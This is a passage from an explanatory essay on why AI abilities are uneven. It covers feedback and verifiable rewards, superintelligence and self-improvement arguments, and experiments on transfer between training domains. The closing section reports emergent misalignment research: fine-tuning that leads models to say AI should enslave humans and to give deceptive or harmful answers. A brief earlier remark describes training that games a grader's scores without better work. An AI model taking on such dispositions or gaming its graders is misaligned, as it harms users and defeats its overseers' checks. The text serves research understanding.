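Karpathy uses a similar argument to link jaggedness to verifiable rewards. In late 2025 he wrote that a task suits reinforcement learning if the system can restart it, attempt it a great many times, and get an automatic score for each attempt. Programming puzzles and mathematics problems with known answers meet all three conditions. For tasks that don't, developers have to rely on weaker methods such as imitation, or hope that skills generalise from other tasks.

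His conditions closely resemble those for human expertise: repeated tasks, long practice and clear feedback. They don't guarantee validity, because an automatic score can be wrong even when it is quick and unambiguous. For example, a program may pass every test its authors thought of and still fail when a customer uses it.

AI differs from human experts mainly in how much it can practice. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and a program playing against itself can exceed that in a day. The length of a career limits how far good feedback can take a person, while a machine is limited mostly by computing power. So if feedback is as important as Shanteau thought, the gap in ability between domains with good feedback and those with poor feedback should be wider for AI than for human professionals.

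Pretraining works against this unevenness, because it can give a model a fair amount of skill even in domains where nobody checks the results. But text written by human experts mostly contains what they know, so a system that only imitated them would probably struggle to get far beyond the best of them, except by combining many people's knowledge or working faster.

### Training as a finite budget

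Shu and Wei (2026) turn the idea of limited resources into a mathematical model in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. In their model, a neural network has a score for each of several abilities, and each training step changes those scores. An ability's *share* of the step is the size of its change divided by the total size of all the changes, so the shares add up to 1.

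Each step also has a size, which is how much of the training budget it spends. Multiplying each step's size by the ability's share, and adding up the results over all of training, gives the ability's total allocation, *W*. The allocations of all the abilities add up to the whole budget. Shu and Wei define jaggedness, *J*, as the variance of the abilities' gains, which is the average squared distance from the mean gain. (Their definition leaves out the comparison with people.)

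The model makes three assumptions. Scores change smoothly as the network changes. No training step makes any of the abilities worse. Finally, each unit of allocation buys at least *α* and at most *β* units of improvement. The main theorem then states that

*J* ≥ *α*² × (variance of *W*) − *K*,

where *K* is an error term that becomes negligible when the steps are small enough. In words, if training spreads its budget unevenly, the abilities must improve unevenly. A further theorem states that, with a fixed budget, giving more to one ability lowers the minimum improvement that the model guarantees for the rest.

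The main theorem is not true in general, because the improvement from each unit of training can change over time. Suppose the first two units go 80 percent to programming and 20 percent to law, and each unit adds one point of ability. The third unit is split the other way but adds two points. Programming has then received 1.8 units and law only 1.2, yet both have gained two points. The theorem holds if the shares stay the same. Otherwise it describes a plausible tendency, and Shu and Wei report no experiments that measure its strength.

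Even where the tendency holds, several things can counteract it. Two abilities may be *coupled*, so that changes that improve one also improve the other. Coupling is the model's version of transfer, and with enough coupling, a narrow training programme could produce broad gains. Reinforcement learning experiments can test how much coupling real systems have. Developers can also add a separate training objective for a neglected ability. Shu and Wei show that a large enough objective will give that ability a positive share.

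A bigger training budget would also help, though it might leave the profile just as uneven. If law receives 1 percent of the training and the budget grows a hundredfold, law then receives as much training as the whole system did before. Under this model, even the weakest ability could eventually pass the best human experts, but there is reason to expect that abilities will pass them at different times.

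### Which domains should lead and lag

AI should fall furthest behind people where people get plenty of useful feedback and computers don't. Where feedback is poor for both, people also learn little, so the standard an AI has to beat is low. For example, a system that had read the research on reoffending might make better parole decisions than most parole officers, even if its decisions weren't very good.

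The arguments so far then give roughly these predictions:

| Conditions for learning | Examples | Expected level compared with the best human experts |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can score many attempts quickly and accurately | Board games, formal proofs, programming puzzles | Far ahead, and first to get there |
| Clear results, but each one takes time or money | Drug development, experimental chemistry | Ahead at analysis and planning, held back by the pace of experiments |
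| People get constant feedback that computers rarely receive | Nursing, repairing old machinery, leading a team | Behind for longest |
| Useful cues exist, but feedback is poor for everyone | Choosing staff, parole decisions, counselling | Close to experts or modestly ahead |
| Hardly any reliable cues | Prices of individual shares, politics five years ahead | No large lead, because neither people nor AI can do well |

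The same differences should appear within a single job. A system should be better at writing code that passes its tests than at writing code that colleagues can easily change three years later. In law, it should be better at finding a relevant case than at noticing that the client would rather not go to court.

The table is based on the assumption that skills transfer little between domains. The third row would be wrong if training on proofs and programming improved systems' ability to lead a team about as much as direct training would. It would also be wrong if developers found a cheap way to collect the feedback that nurses and mechanics get. Cameras, sensors and robots might provide some of it, though feedback on repairs will still come slowly for a machine that breaks down only once a year.

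### When another model does the marking

A program can't check whether a counselling session helped, but developers can ask experts to write a *rubric*, a list of things a good counsellor would do, such as asking about suicidal thoughts before giving advice. A second language model, the *grader*, can then score each session against the rubric, and a third can play the client. The system can then practise thousands of conversations without a real client or a six-month wait to see the outcome, which removes much of mathematics' advantage.

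This is a serious objection to the feedback argument, and a human example supports it. Intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, but the Good Judgment Project created good feedback for part of their work by asking questions with fixed deadlines and scoring every answer. The superforecasters' average error score fell from 0.25 at the end of the first year to 0.07 a year later, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Easier questions or better teamwork may explain some of that change, but it seems that a domain can have poor experts simply because nobody has scored their work.

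The forecasters, however, learned from actual events whether they were right. A rubric makes feedback faster but not more accurate. If counsellors are wrong about what helps people, their rubric will contain the same mistake, and a system that trains on it will become extremely good at methods that don't work. Simulated clients have a similar weakness, since they may respond well to advice that real people would ignore.

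Graders can still take a system beyond the experts who wrote the rubric, because judging is often easier than doing. Many readers can recognize a good novel but couldn't write one. If a system makes a thousand attempts and the grader reliably picks out the best, training can make the best attempt typical, and then the process can start again. Once the grader can no longer tell which of two attempts is better, the process stops working, and further training mostly teaches the system to get higher scores without doing better work.

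In a domain like counselling, then, a system will most likely reach the level of a good expert, perhaps go somewhat beyond it, and then improve more slowly. Developers could help it improve further by occasionally checking the grader against real outcomes, such as how clients are doing six months later. If a system trained only on rubrics and simulated clients helped real people far more than the best counsellors do, that would be strong evidence that real-world feedback matters less than Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein's work suggests.

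## The case for broadly superhuman AI

People who expect AI to become superhuman in nearly every domain can accept that expertise depends on specific knowledge. They think a machine could acquire that knowledge for every domain, because it would have far more time than a person and could copy what other machines know. Some also expect a capable enough system to find and fix its own weak areas.

### What "superintelligence" means

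The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives the usual definition of a superintelligence: an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains "in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. It could be one computer or a network of them. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they don't qualify because they aren't intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

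Some tasks leave no room to do much better than people. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky therefore requires a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans in a domain or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. At tic-tac-toe, for example, it can't beat a careful person, but it is optimal because it never makes a mistake.

To expect that anyone will build a system that meets these definitions, we need some reason to think a single system could surpass the best people in so many domains.

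### One brain, many domains

The human brain evolved to solve our distant ancestors' problems, yet people have used much the same brain to play chess, price bonds and calculate the orbits of planets. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares people with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization*, roughly the ability to find good solutions in many domains without wasting effort. By this definition, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had very little intelligence, because it could only play chess.

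If one brain can learn so many domains it did not evolve for, those domains must have something in common that a general learner can use. A machine that was better than humans at this common part should be better than them in many of those domains.

This is compatible with the evidence that expertise is narrow. A chess master who takes up chemistry has to start more or less from the beginning, but can learn it, which Deep Blue couldn't. People's general ability is mostly the ability to learn, and what they learn stays fairly specific.

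The argument overstates what individual brains can do, though. People developed calculus and rocketry over many generations, and a person raised without teachers or books would learn to work in very few new domains. Part of human generality is therefore an ability to absorb what others have found out, and pretraining seems to give AI systems a lot of this ability. We also judge human generality only by the domains people managed to master, and Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar complaint, although those domains include most of the ones anyone cares about.

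### The general factor in human test scores

Research on intelligence tests seems to support the idea that different abilities share a common part. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered the general factor in 1904, when he found that people's scores were correlated even on mental tests that looked nothing alike. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found the same pattern in all of them, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*).

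To extract the factor, researchers give many people the same set of tests and calculate the correlation between every pair. They then look for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, which measures how much people's scores differ. In the simplest case, there are *n* tests and every pair has the same correlation, *r*. The best weighted total then accounts for this share of the variance:

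(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.33, the share is about 40 percent. If the ten tests were unrelated, it would be 10 percent, which is what a single test would account for by itself.

Real correlations vary between pairs of tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, analysed ten tests taken by 1,091 people in Scotland at about age 70. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.62, and the general factor accounted for 43 percent of the total variance. That share is typical, since Carroll's figure was around 40 percent and Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give a usual range of 40 to 60 percent.

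A factor of this size still allows a lot of unevenness. People three standard deviations above average on it, roughly one in 740, would be good at nearly everything but usually not the best at any of it. If the factor accounts for 40 percent of the variance in every test, each test correlates with it at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4). On any single test, these people would therefore average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about the top 3 percent.

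Nobody knows what causes the factor. Many researchers think it reflects some general property of the brain, such as processing speed. Conway and colleagues think there may be no general ability. In their *process overlap theory*, each test draws on several mental processes, and different tests share some of them. For example, if a vocabulary test uses processes A and B, a puzzle uses B and C, and a memory test uses A and C, then every pair of tests shares a process. Scores on all three tests are therefore correlated, even though no process appears in all three.

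Either explanation is compatible with the meta-analyses that found almost no far transfer. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, while transfer describes how one person changes with practice. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but exercising your arms won't lengthen your legs. Likewise, a chess course can teach someone a lot about chess without changing whatever the tests have in common.

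The general factor in human intelligence is weak evidence about AI because it comes from comparing people who have similar brains and, in most studies, fairly similar schooling. Researchers have to test AI systems to find out whether they show a general factor of their own.

### What schooling does to intelligence

School lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it resembles the training of a large AI system more than a chess course does. It also provides the best evidence that broad training has broad effects on people. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies with 615,812 participants.

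Since intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, a simple comparison of graduates with early leavers would be misleading. The studies dealt with this in three ways:

| Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year of education, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Adults with more and less education, adjusting for a test they took when young | 1.2 |
| People who did and didn't have to stay longer after a change in the law | 2.1 |
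| Children just old enough to start school one year and those who had to wait for the next | 5.2 |

The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so even the smallest of these gains is fairly large for a single year. The gains appeared on tests of reasoning and memory as well as vocabulary and general knowledge. Checks found little sign of publication bias.

The highest estimate needs some caution because the children were about ten years old and no study followed them to see whether the gain lasted. Many of the tests also covered subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. But the children still gained 3.8 points on the other tests, compared with 6.2 on the school subjects.

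The lowest estimate may be too high. A childhood test measures intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the head start of people who go on to university, and the rest looks like an effect of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this in one large British study, along with a flaw in the study's adult test, and the gain from higher education fell to 0.4 points a year. The estimates from changes in the law don't have this problem, and the gains they measure show no sign of fading as people get older.

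Researchers disagree about exactly what improves. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell, because most of their studies reported scores on separate tests. The Scottish data allow a more direct check, since most of the participants had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. If schooling raised general ability, it should have raised each score in proportion to how closely that test was related to the general factor. Ritchie and colleagues found that the best-fitting model was instead one in which schooling improved seven of the ten skills directly and didn't change the general factor. The largest effect was on remembering a story, while three tests of short-term memory showed no clear effect. But the models with a general effect also fitted the data well, so this result isn't decisive.

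Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) seem to disagree in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*. Among 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11, they found that schooling improved knowledge, reasoning and working memory, and raised a general-factor score by 0.14 standard deviations. But that score is a weighted total of the test scores, so it rises whenever enough separate skills improve. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes *mutualism*, the view that narrow abilities help one another grow, as when good reasoning makes it easier to learn from books. On this view, both sides are partly right, because school could teach only narrow skills and still lead to broader gains later.

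If school raises general ability, an AI system with broad training might do well even in domains its developers left out. If school instead teaches many specific skills, developers would have to cover each domain, but they could still end up with a very broad system. Either way, school doesn't bring a person anywhere near expert level in everything.

### One working life

People also lack the time to master many fields. Suppose it takes 10,000 hours of study and practice to reach expert level in a field, or about ten years at 20 hours a week. The real figure surely varies a lot. Fifty fields would then take 500,000 hours, or 250 years at 2,000 hours a year. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years has only 90,000 hours, which is enough for nine fields.

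Even if overlap between fields halved the time needed for every field after the first, learning all fifty would still take 255,000 hours, or almost three careers. For all fifty to fit into one career, each later field could take only about 1,600 hours, a sixth of the time the first one took. Skills also fade without use, and practicing each field for two hours a week would take 100 hours a week.

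Nobody has had time to become an expert in fifty fields, so the lack of such experts is weak evidence about whether one mind could master that many.

A developer can train one model on all fifty fields together, dividing the work among thousands of computers so that it takes months instead of centuries. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because pretraining already does something like it. Training on every field doesn't guarantee expert performance in each, because that also requires good enough material or feedback, and learning one task can interfere with another.

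AI systems are easy to copy. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that a new copy of an artificial mind can start with everything its predecessors knew, while every human child has to learn from scratch. But copying a system doesn't add new skills, so a thousand copies of the chess computer Deep Blue would be no better at chemistry than one.

To gain breadth, the copies would have to learn different things and then share them, and this is the least certain part of the case. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, suggests that a team of AIs could clone whichever member had some expertise by copying its memories. This is simple if the memories are written notes. However, notes contain only what someone can put into words, and much of a chess master's skill is recognising patterns that the master can't list.

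Developers could instead train one copy further on law and another on chemistry, which would change the numbers inside each network. Combining the two sets of changes can damage both skills. A safer method is to record what all the copies did and how it turned out, then train the next model on those records. That takes much longer than copying a file and requires the recorded results to be reliable.

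Where such records exist, pooling them would weaken one reason to expect AI to lag in practical work. A mechanic who looks after one machine that breaks down once a year learns very slowly, but a model whose copies look after 10,000 such machines would have about 27 breakdowns a day to learn from.

People also get around the one-lifetime limit by working in teams. A company can employ specialists in fifty fields, so an AI system that outperforms every individual may not outperform the company. Having all the knowledge in one system might help it notice connections that specialists miss. But people often miss connections between things they already know, as most of Gick and Holyoak's readers did with the fortress story and the tumour problem.

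### Could a system repair its own weak areas?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one, and so on. Bostrom describes a version of this process that begins with a "seed AI", a system advanced enough to improve itself, and reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

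An uneven system might become broadly superhuman without being good at everything to begin with. If it were a poor counsellor but an excellent AI researcher, it could work out why its counselling was poor, design better training and produce a successor without the fault. A system that was very good at learning might not need to be such a good researcher, because it could study whatever it was bad at.

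Yudkowsky illustrates the disagreement about self-improvement with a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter and so on, for a total of two units. If *k* stays above 1, improvement keeps accelerating until something stops it.

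There is a respectable case for a low value. In many computing problems, each equal step forward takes several times as much work as the last. Suppose progress equals the base-10 logarithm of the work done. Then 1,000 units of work give 3 units of progress. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the work to 1,003 but progress to only about 3.001. Yudkowsky doubts that intelligence is like this, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it is hard to know how much we can learn about engineering from evolution. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated content rather than on a few deep insights.

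But fixing weak areas does not require an intelligence explosion. Human researchers regularly fix weaknesses in AI systems without becoming smarter. A system as good as those researchers could presumably do the same, even if *k* were well below 1. Current models may still be some way from this. When Epoch AI asked two of them to invent a training method, they fell far short of a recent one invented by humans.

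A harder problem is that a system must be able to recognize when it is doing badly. Claude Fable 5.2 did not recognize that its website about Auden's course was joyless until Mollick complained. If a model can't distinguish dull writing from lively writing, it also can't determine whether a new training method has made its writing less dull. People could judge the writing instead, but then the model would improve only as fast as they could read.

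AI research also takes computing power. *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that a smarter researcher would learn more from each training run but would still have to pay for the run and wait for the result. If computing power is limited, a system would probably start with the weaknesses that take the least of it to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already handles those weaknesses well, so self-repair could make the system more uneven for a time.

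### Domains that limit everyone

Even a perfect learner would not be far ahead of people in every domain, because luck decides some outcomes. If the best possible forecaster would be right 60 percent of the time on some type of political question, and the best people are right 58 percent of the time, no machine could beat them by more than two percentage points. Such a machine could still count as superintelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, which makes the same allowance for tic-tac-toe. We rarely know where the limit is, but the superforecasters' results suggest that most experts are well short of it.

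Slow experiments also limit everyone. If researchers spend four-fifths of a project waiting for results, a system that did all the thinking instantly would finish it only 1.25 times as fast. It could gain more by choosing better experiments. If one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, a system that picked candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten would produce three times as many drugs from the same number of trials.

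Missing data can limit performance as firmly as luck does. No amount of intelligence would let someone learn a language whose last speaker died without leaving any record of it. People can't learn it either, so AI is not behind them there. AI falls behind when people have information that machines don't, as in nursing. A longer working life and more copies won't make up for that until someone finds a way to record what nurses notice or lets the machines work on the ward.

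## Whether training in one domain improves an AI system in others

Training a language model in one domain often raises its scores in others, sometimes by a lot. Most of the improvement seems to come from the model making better use of what it learned in pretraining. The improvement is also unreliable. Practice in mathematics made one model better at planning but another slightly worse. People who think skills are separate would hardly have predicted that logic puzzles could help with olympiad mathematics, and so many drops in scores would have surprised people who think one general ability lies behind most skilled work.

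### What a fair test needs

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go and beat the strongest existing programs at all three. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers each time, so nothing the chess network learned could help the Go network. Only the training method, which people had designed, carried over. AlphaZero was therefore more like a collection of separate programs than a chess master who takes up Go, and its results are not evidence that learning one game helps with another.

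To test whether training transfers, researchers need to train a model in one domain, test it in others before and after, and check that the test questions weren't in its earlier training. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to this in *Breaking Barriers*. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems. The first copy trained on mathematics, the second on programming, and the third on questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. The team removed any overlap between these problems and the tests. Training in mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge questions improved both mathematics and programming.

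The same team also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the developers trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. This comparison is weaker evidence because the developers used different methods and often trained on several domains at once.

Even the better experiment has two weaknesses. Hu and colleagues could clean their own training problems, but not the enormous body of text used in pretraining. A model may also improve after almost any extra training, just from practice at answering questions. An active control group would show how much of the gain comes from that practice, but experiments on AI rarely include one.

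### Practising only mathematics

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems.

| Test (scores in percent) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
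|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved on all the other tests. The same difference appeared in a comparison of more than 20 models from other developers, where training method seemed to matter more than model size.

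This may be because reinforcement learning works on a model's own attempts, so it mostly makes some of the model's existing habits more common. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities the model gave to words much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, many of the words whose probabilities shifted were logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

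Some of these scores probably reflect how the model was tested more than what it can do. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right. A score of 2.3 percent suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the required form, which doesn't mean it had forgotten the facts. The 55-point gain in planning is also suspicious. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only about 12 points for the same untrained model on the same planning benchmark, from 54.3 to 66.1 after mathematics practice.

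Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same mathematics problems to a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and many of the results were reversed. Gemma's planning score fell by 4 points. Its score for using software tools rose by 9, while Qwen's fell by 8. Both models got worse at following instructions.

The Qwen model came straight from pretraining, while Google had already trained Gemma to answer questions. Gemma also gained only 2.5 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 19 for Qwen, so it may have had less improvement to carry over. But if much of Qwen's improvement elsewhere came from getting used to answering questions, we would not expect Gemma to improve in the same way.

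### Which domains benefit

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems for comparing domains. It covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). The team trained a separate copy of a model on 3,000 problems from each domain, then tested every copy in all six domains.

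The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it practiced in another domain, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when it practiced those domains themselves. According to the team, this is because pretraining contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so the model already has abilities there that any reasoning practice can bring out. The team found nearly the same pattern in a model more than four times as large.

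Training in mathematics can carry over very little to zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Two published models whose developers had focused on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100 on these puzzles. Guru's model of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 39.4.

Training in other domains also helped less on hard tests than on easy ones. Training a model on harder mathematics problems rather than a mixture of difficulties raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on simple programming exercises from 82.3 to 73.1.

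Later experiments differ on which domains are most useful to practise. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that mathematics was among the least helpful of six domains. Practice with tables raised scores on simulation by 14.6 points, while mathematics raised them by only 5.0. But in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most helpful of four domains, and practice at writing database queries made a model slightly worse at mathematics. That paper compared the minimum accuracy that a statistical argument can guarantee, not ordinary scores. The models and domains also differed, so both results could be right, but it is too early to rely on a ranking.

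Mixing domains has given more consistent results. In the Guru experiments, a model trained on all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. Yang and colleagues found that training on a random mixture of domains beat training on any single domain on every target. Goldfeder and colleagues warned that tasks can interfere when a network learns them together, but these experiments showed little sign of interference. Training on many domains therefore seems to work even without much transfer between them.

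### A control group for machines

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with something close to an active control group. The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems and was rewarded for correct answers. Another replied to ordinary chat requests, and a separate model scored its replies by what people tend to prefer.

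| Test (percent) | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2, share of comparisons won) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 24 points in programming, but the copy trained on chat gained just as much, so the gain can't have much to do with mathematics in particular. Similarly, in the human studies, most of the apparent benefit of music lessons disappeared when the control group also did something interesting.

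Here, however, both groups really did improve. Yin and colleagues examined the errors on the mathematics test and found that faulty reasoning had dropped from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20 percent in both copies. Badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. It seems that the model could already do more than it usually did, and that many kinds of practice would have brought this out.

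Other evidence supports this view. Cheng, Hao and colleagues mention experiments in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, though this worked much better with Qwen models than with others. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in chess and mathematics in which the quality of a model's predictions at the end of pretraining was a good guide to how well it would do after a lot of reinforcement learning.

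Conversation, by contrast, improved a fair amount with mathematics training but far more with chat training. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did no better at conversation than the mathematics copy. This fits Karpathy's view that abilities grow fastest where a computer can check the answer, because the benefits only partly reach domains where it can't. However, a language model judged the conversations, and the chat copy had been trained to score well with a similar judge, so its lead over the mathematics copy may overstate how much better people would find it.

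### Habits that carry over

Training in one domain can still improve a model's performance in another. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Before training on the puzzles, the model solved 16 percent of the problems at least once. It solved 23 percent after imitating puzzle solutions and 29 percent after reinforcement learning on puzzles. A version that received a bonus for unusual correct solutions solved 36 percent.

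To find out why, the team labelled each passage of the model's reasoning by activity, such as calculating, checking or trying out a guess. Before training, the model hardly ever checked its work on the hard mathematics problems. After imitating puzzle solutions, it checked about four times per problem and began to make tentative guesses and abandon them when they failed. Reinforcement learning then made it calculate and check for longer stretches but cut the guesses by about 70 percent, though the bonus brought many of them back.

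The model's knowledge of mathematics came from its earlier training, not from the puzzles, which taught it habits that made the knowledge more useful. These habits are a good example of Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements. They may not have come entirely from puzzles, though. The model imitated solutions written by a stronger reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that model had probably picked up some of its habits from mathematics.

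Training on chess seems to have a similar effect. According to *ChessArena* (2025), a Qwen model trained on chess got better at logic puzzles, where it took more steps and checked its answers more. Its performance on most other tests stayed about the same.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of how such habits could help with one task and hurt another. In their account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the model favour the strategies that worked on the practice problems most similar to the new one. If training runs to its limit, the chance of picking a strategy that works on the new problem becomes

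(chance, before training, of a strategy that is both favoured and works) / (chance, before training, of any favoured strategy).

Suppose that on a scheduling problem the untrained model tries every case 50 percent of the time, works backwards 30 percent of the time and draws up a table 20 percent of the time. Mathematics practice then makes it stop using tables and choose between the other two methods in the same proportion as before, without changing its knowledge. If only working backwards solves the problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30 percent to 37.5 percent (0.3/0.8). If only the table works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20 percent to zero.

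Real training stops well short of this limit, and the proof makes strong simplifying assumptions. But the team found that mathematics practice narrowed the range of strategies. Over 16 attempts at a question, the average number of different approaches fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts, though those approaches may have been rare rather than new.

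If strategies are what carries over, practice on one problem should help with another that calls for the same kind of reasoning, even when the two are about different things. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that, within mathematics, models gained more from practice that shared an approach with the test problems than from practice that shared their topic. People often fail to notice that two problems share an approach, as most readers of the fortress story did.

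### How quickly the gains fade

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 64 programming problems, then measured how well its learning transferred to versions that shared less and less with the originals. To compare two training methods fairly, they evaluated each at a point where both had learned the original problems about equally well.

| Test problems | Solved before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
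|---|---|---|---|
| The same problems | 26% | 71% | 69% |
| The same problems in another programming language | 24% | 63% | 44% |
| The same problems with a new story | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Different problems that need the same type of algorithm | 24% | 32% | 18% |
| Programming problems chosen without regard to the originals | 22% | 34% | 20% |

Changing only the story in a problem eliminated all the model's gains from imitation, while its gains from reinforcement learning shrank but never disappeared. Oddly, the reinforcement learning gains were no smaller on unrelated problems than on problems of the same type. The gain that remained on unrelated problems probably has little to do with the 64 problems themselves, and looks more like the general improvement that Yin and colleagues' model got from chat practice.

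The sliding-puzzle model shows how narrow imitation can be without pretraining. Bhatia trained it to copy the moves of a "teacher" program, and on 2,996 of 3,000 scrambled boards it played exactly the moves the teacher would have. Yet on the board one move from the solution, it gave the wrong moves a total probability of more than 97 percent.

Every solution in the model's training data passed through a board like that just before the end, so the model had been trained on the right final move a million times. But a nearly finished board was almost never the starting position. The model had learned to continue the teacher's solutions without learning the goal of the puzzle.

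Pretraining and better training data can help skills transfer. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model learned from records of game play that ranked the possible moves and showed what each would lead to. Its win rate at games it had never practised rose from 15 to 45 percent. This transfer was still only between games, although another Qwen model in the paper also improved at mathematics.

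### When bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, researchers discovered that training a model on a narrow task could change its behaviour in almost every domain. They used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every example answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

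The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But on a selection of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with zero before. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, harmful advice and praise for Nazi ideology. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

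Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply. Although the effect was very broad, it was stronger when questions looked like the training examples, for instance when they asked for an answer in the form of code.

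The bad character seems to have been available in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in the original model that was used in fine-tuning on bad examples from each of four unrelated domains. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

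So can a disposition spread where a skill does not? Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide some evidence. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and abuse, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the examples. They scored each change as a share of the room there was to get worse:

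(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

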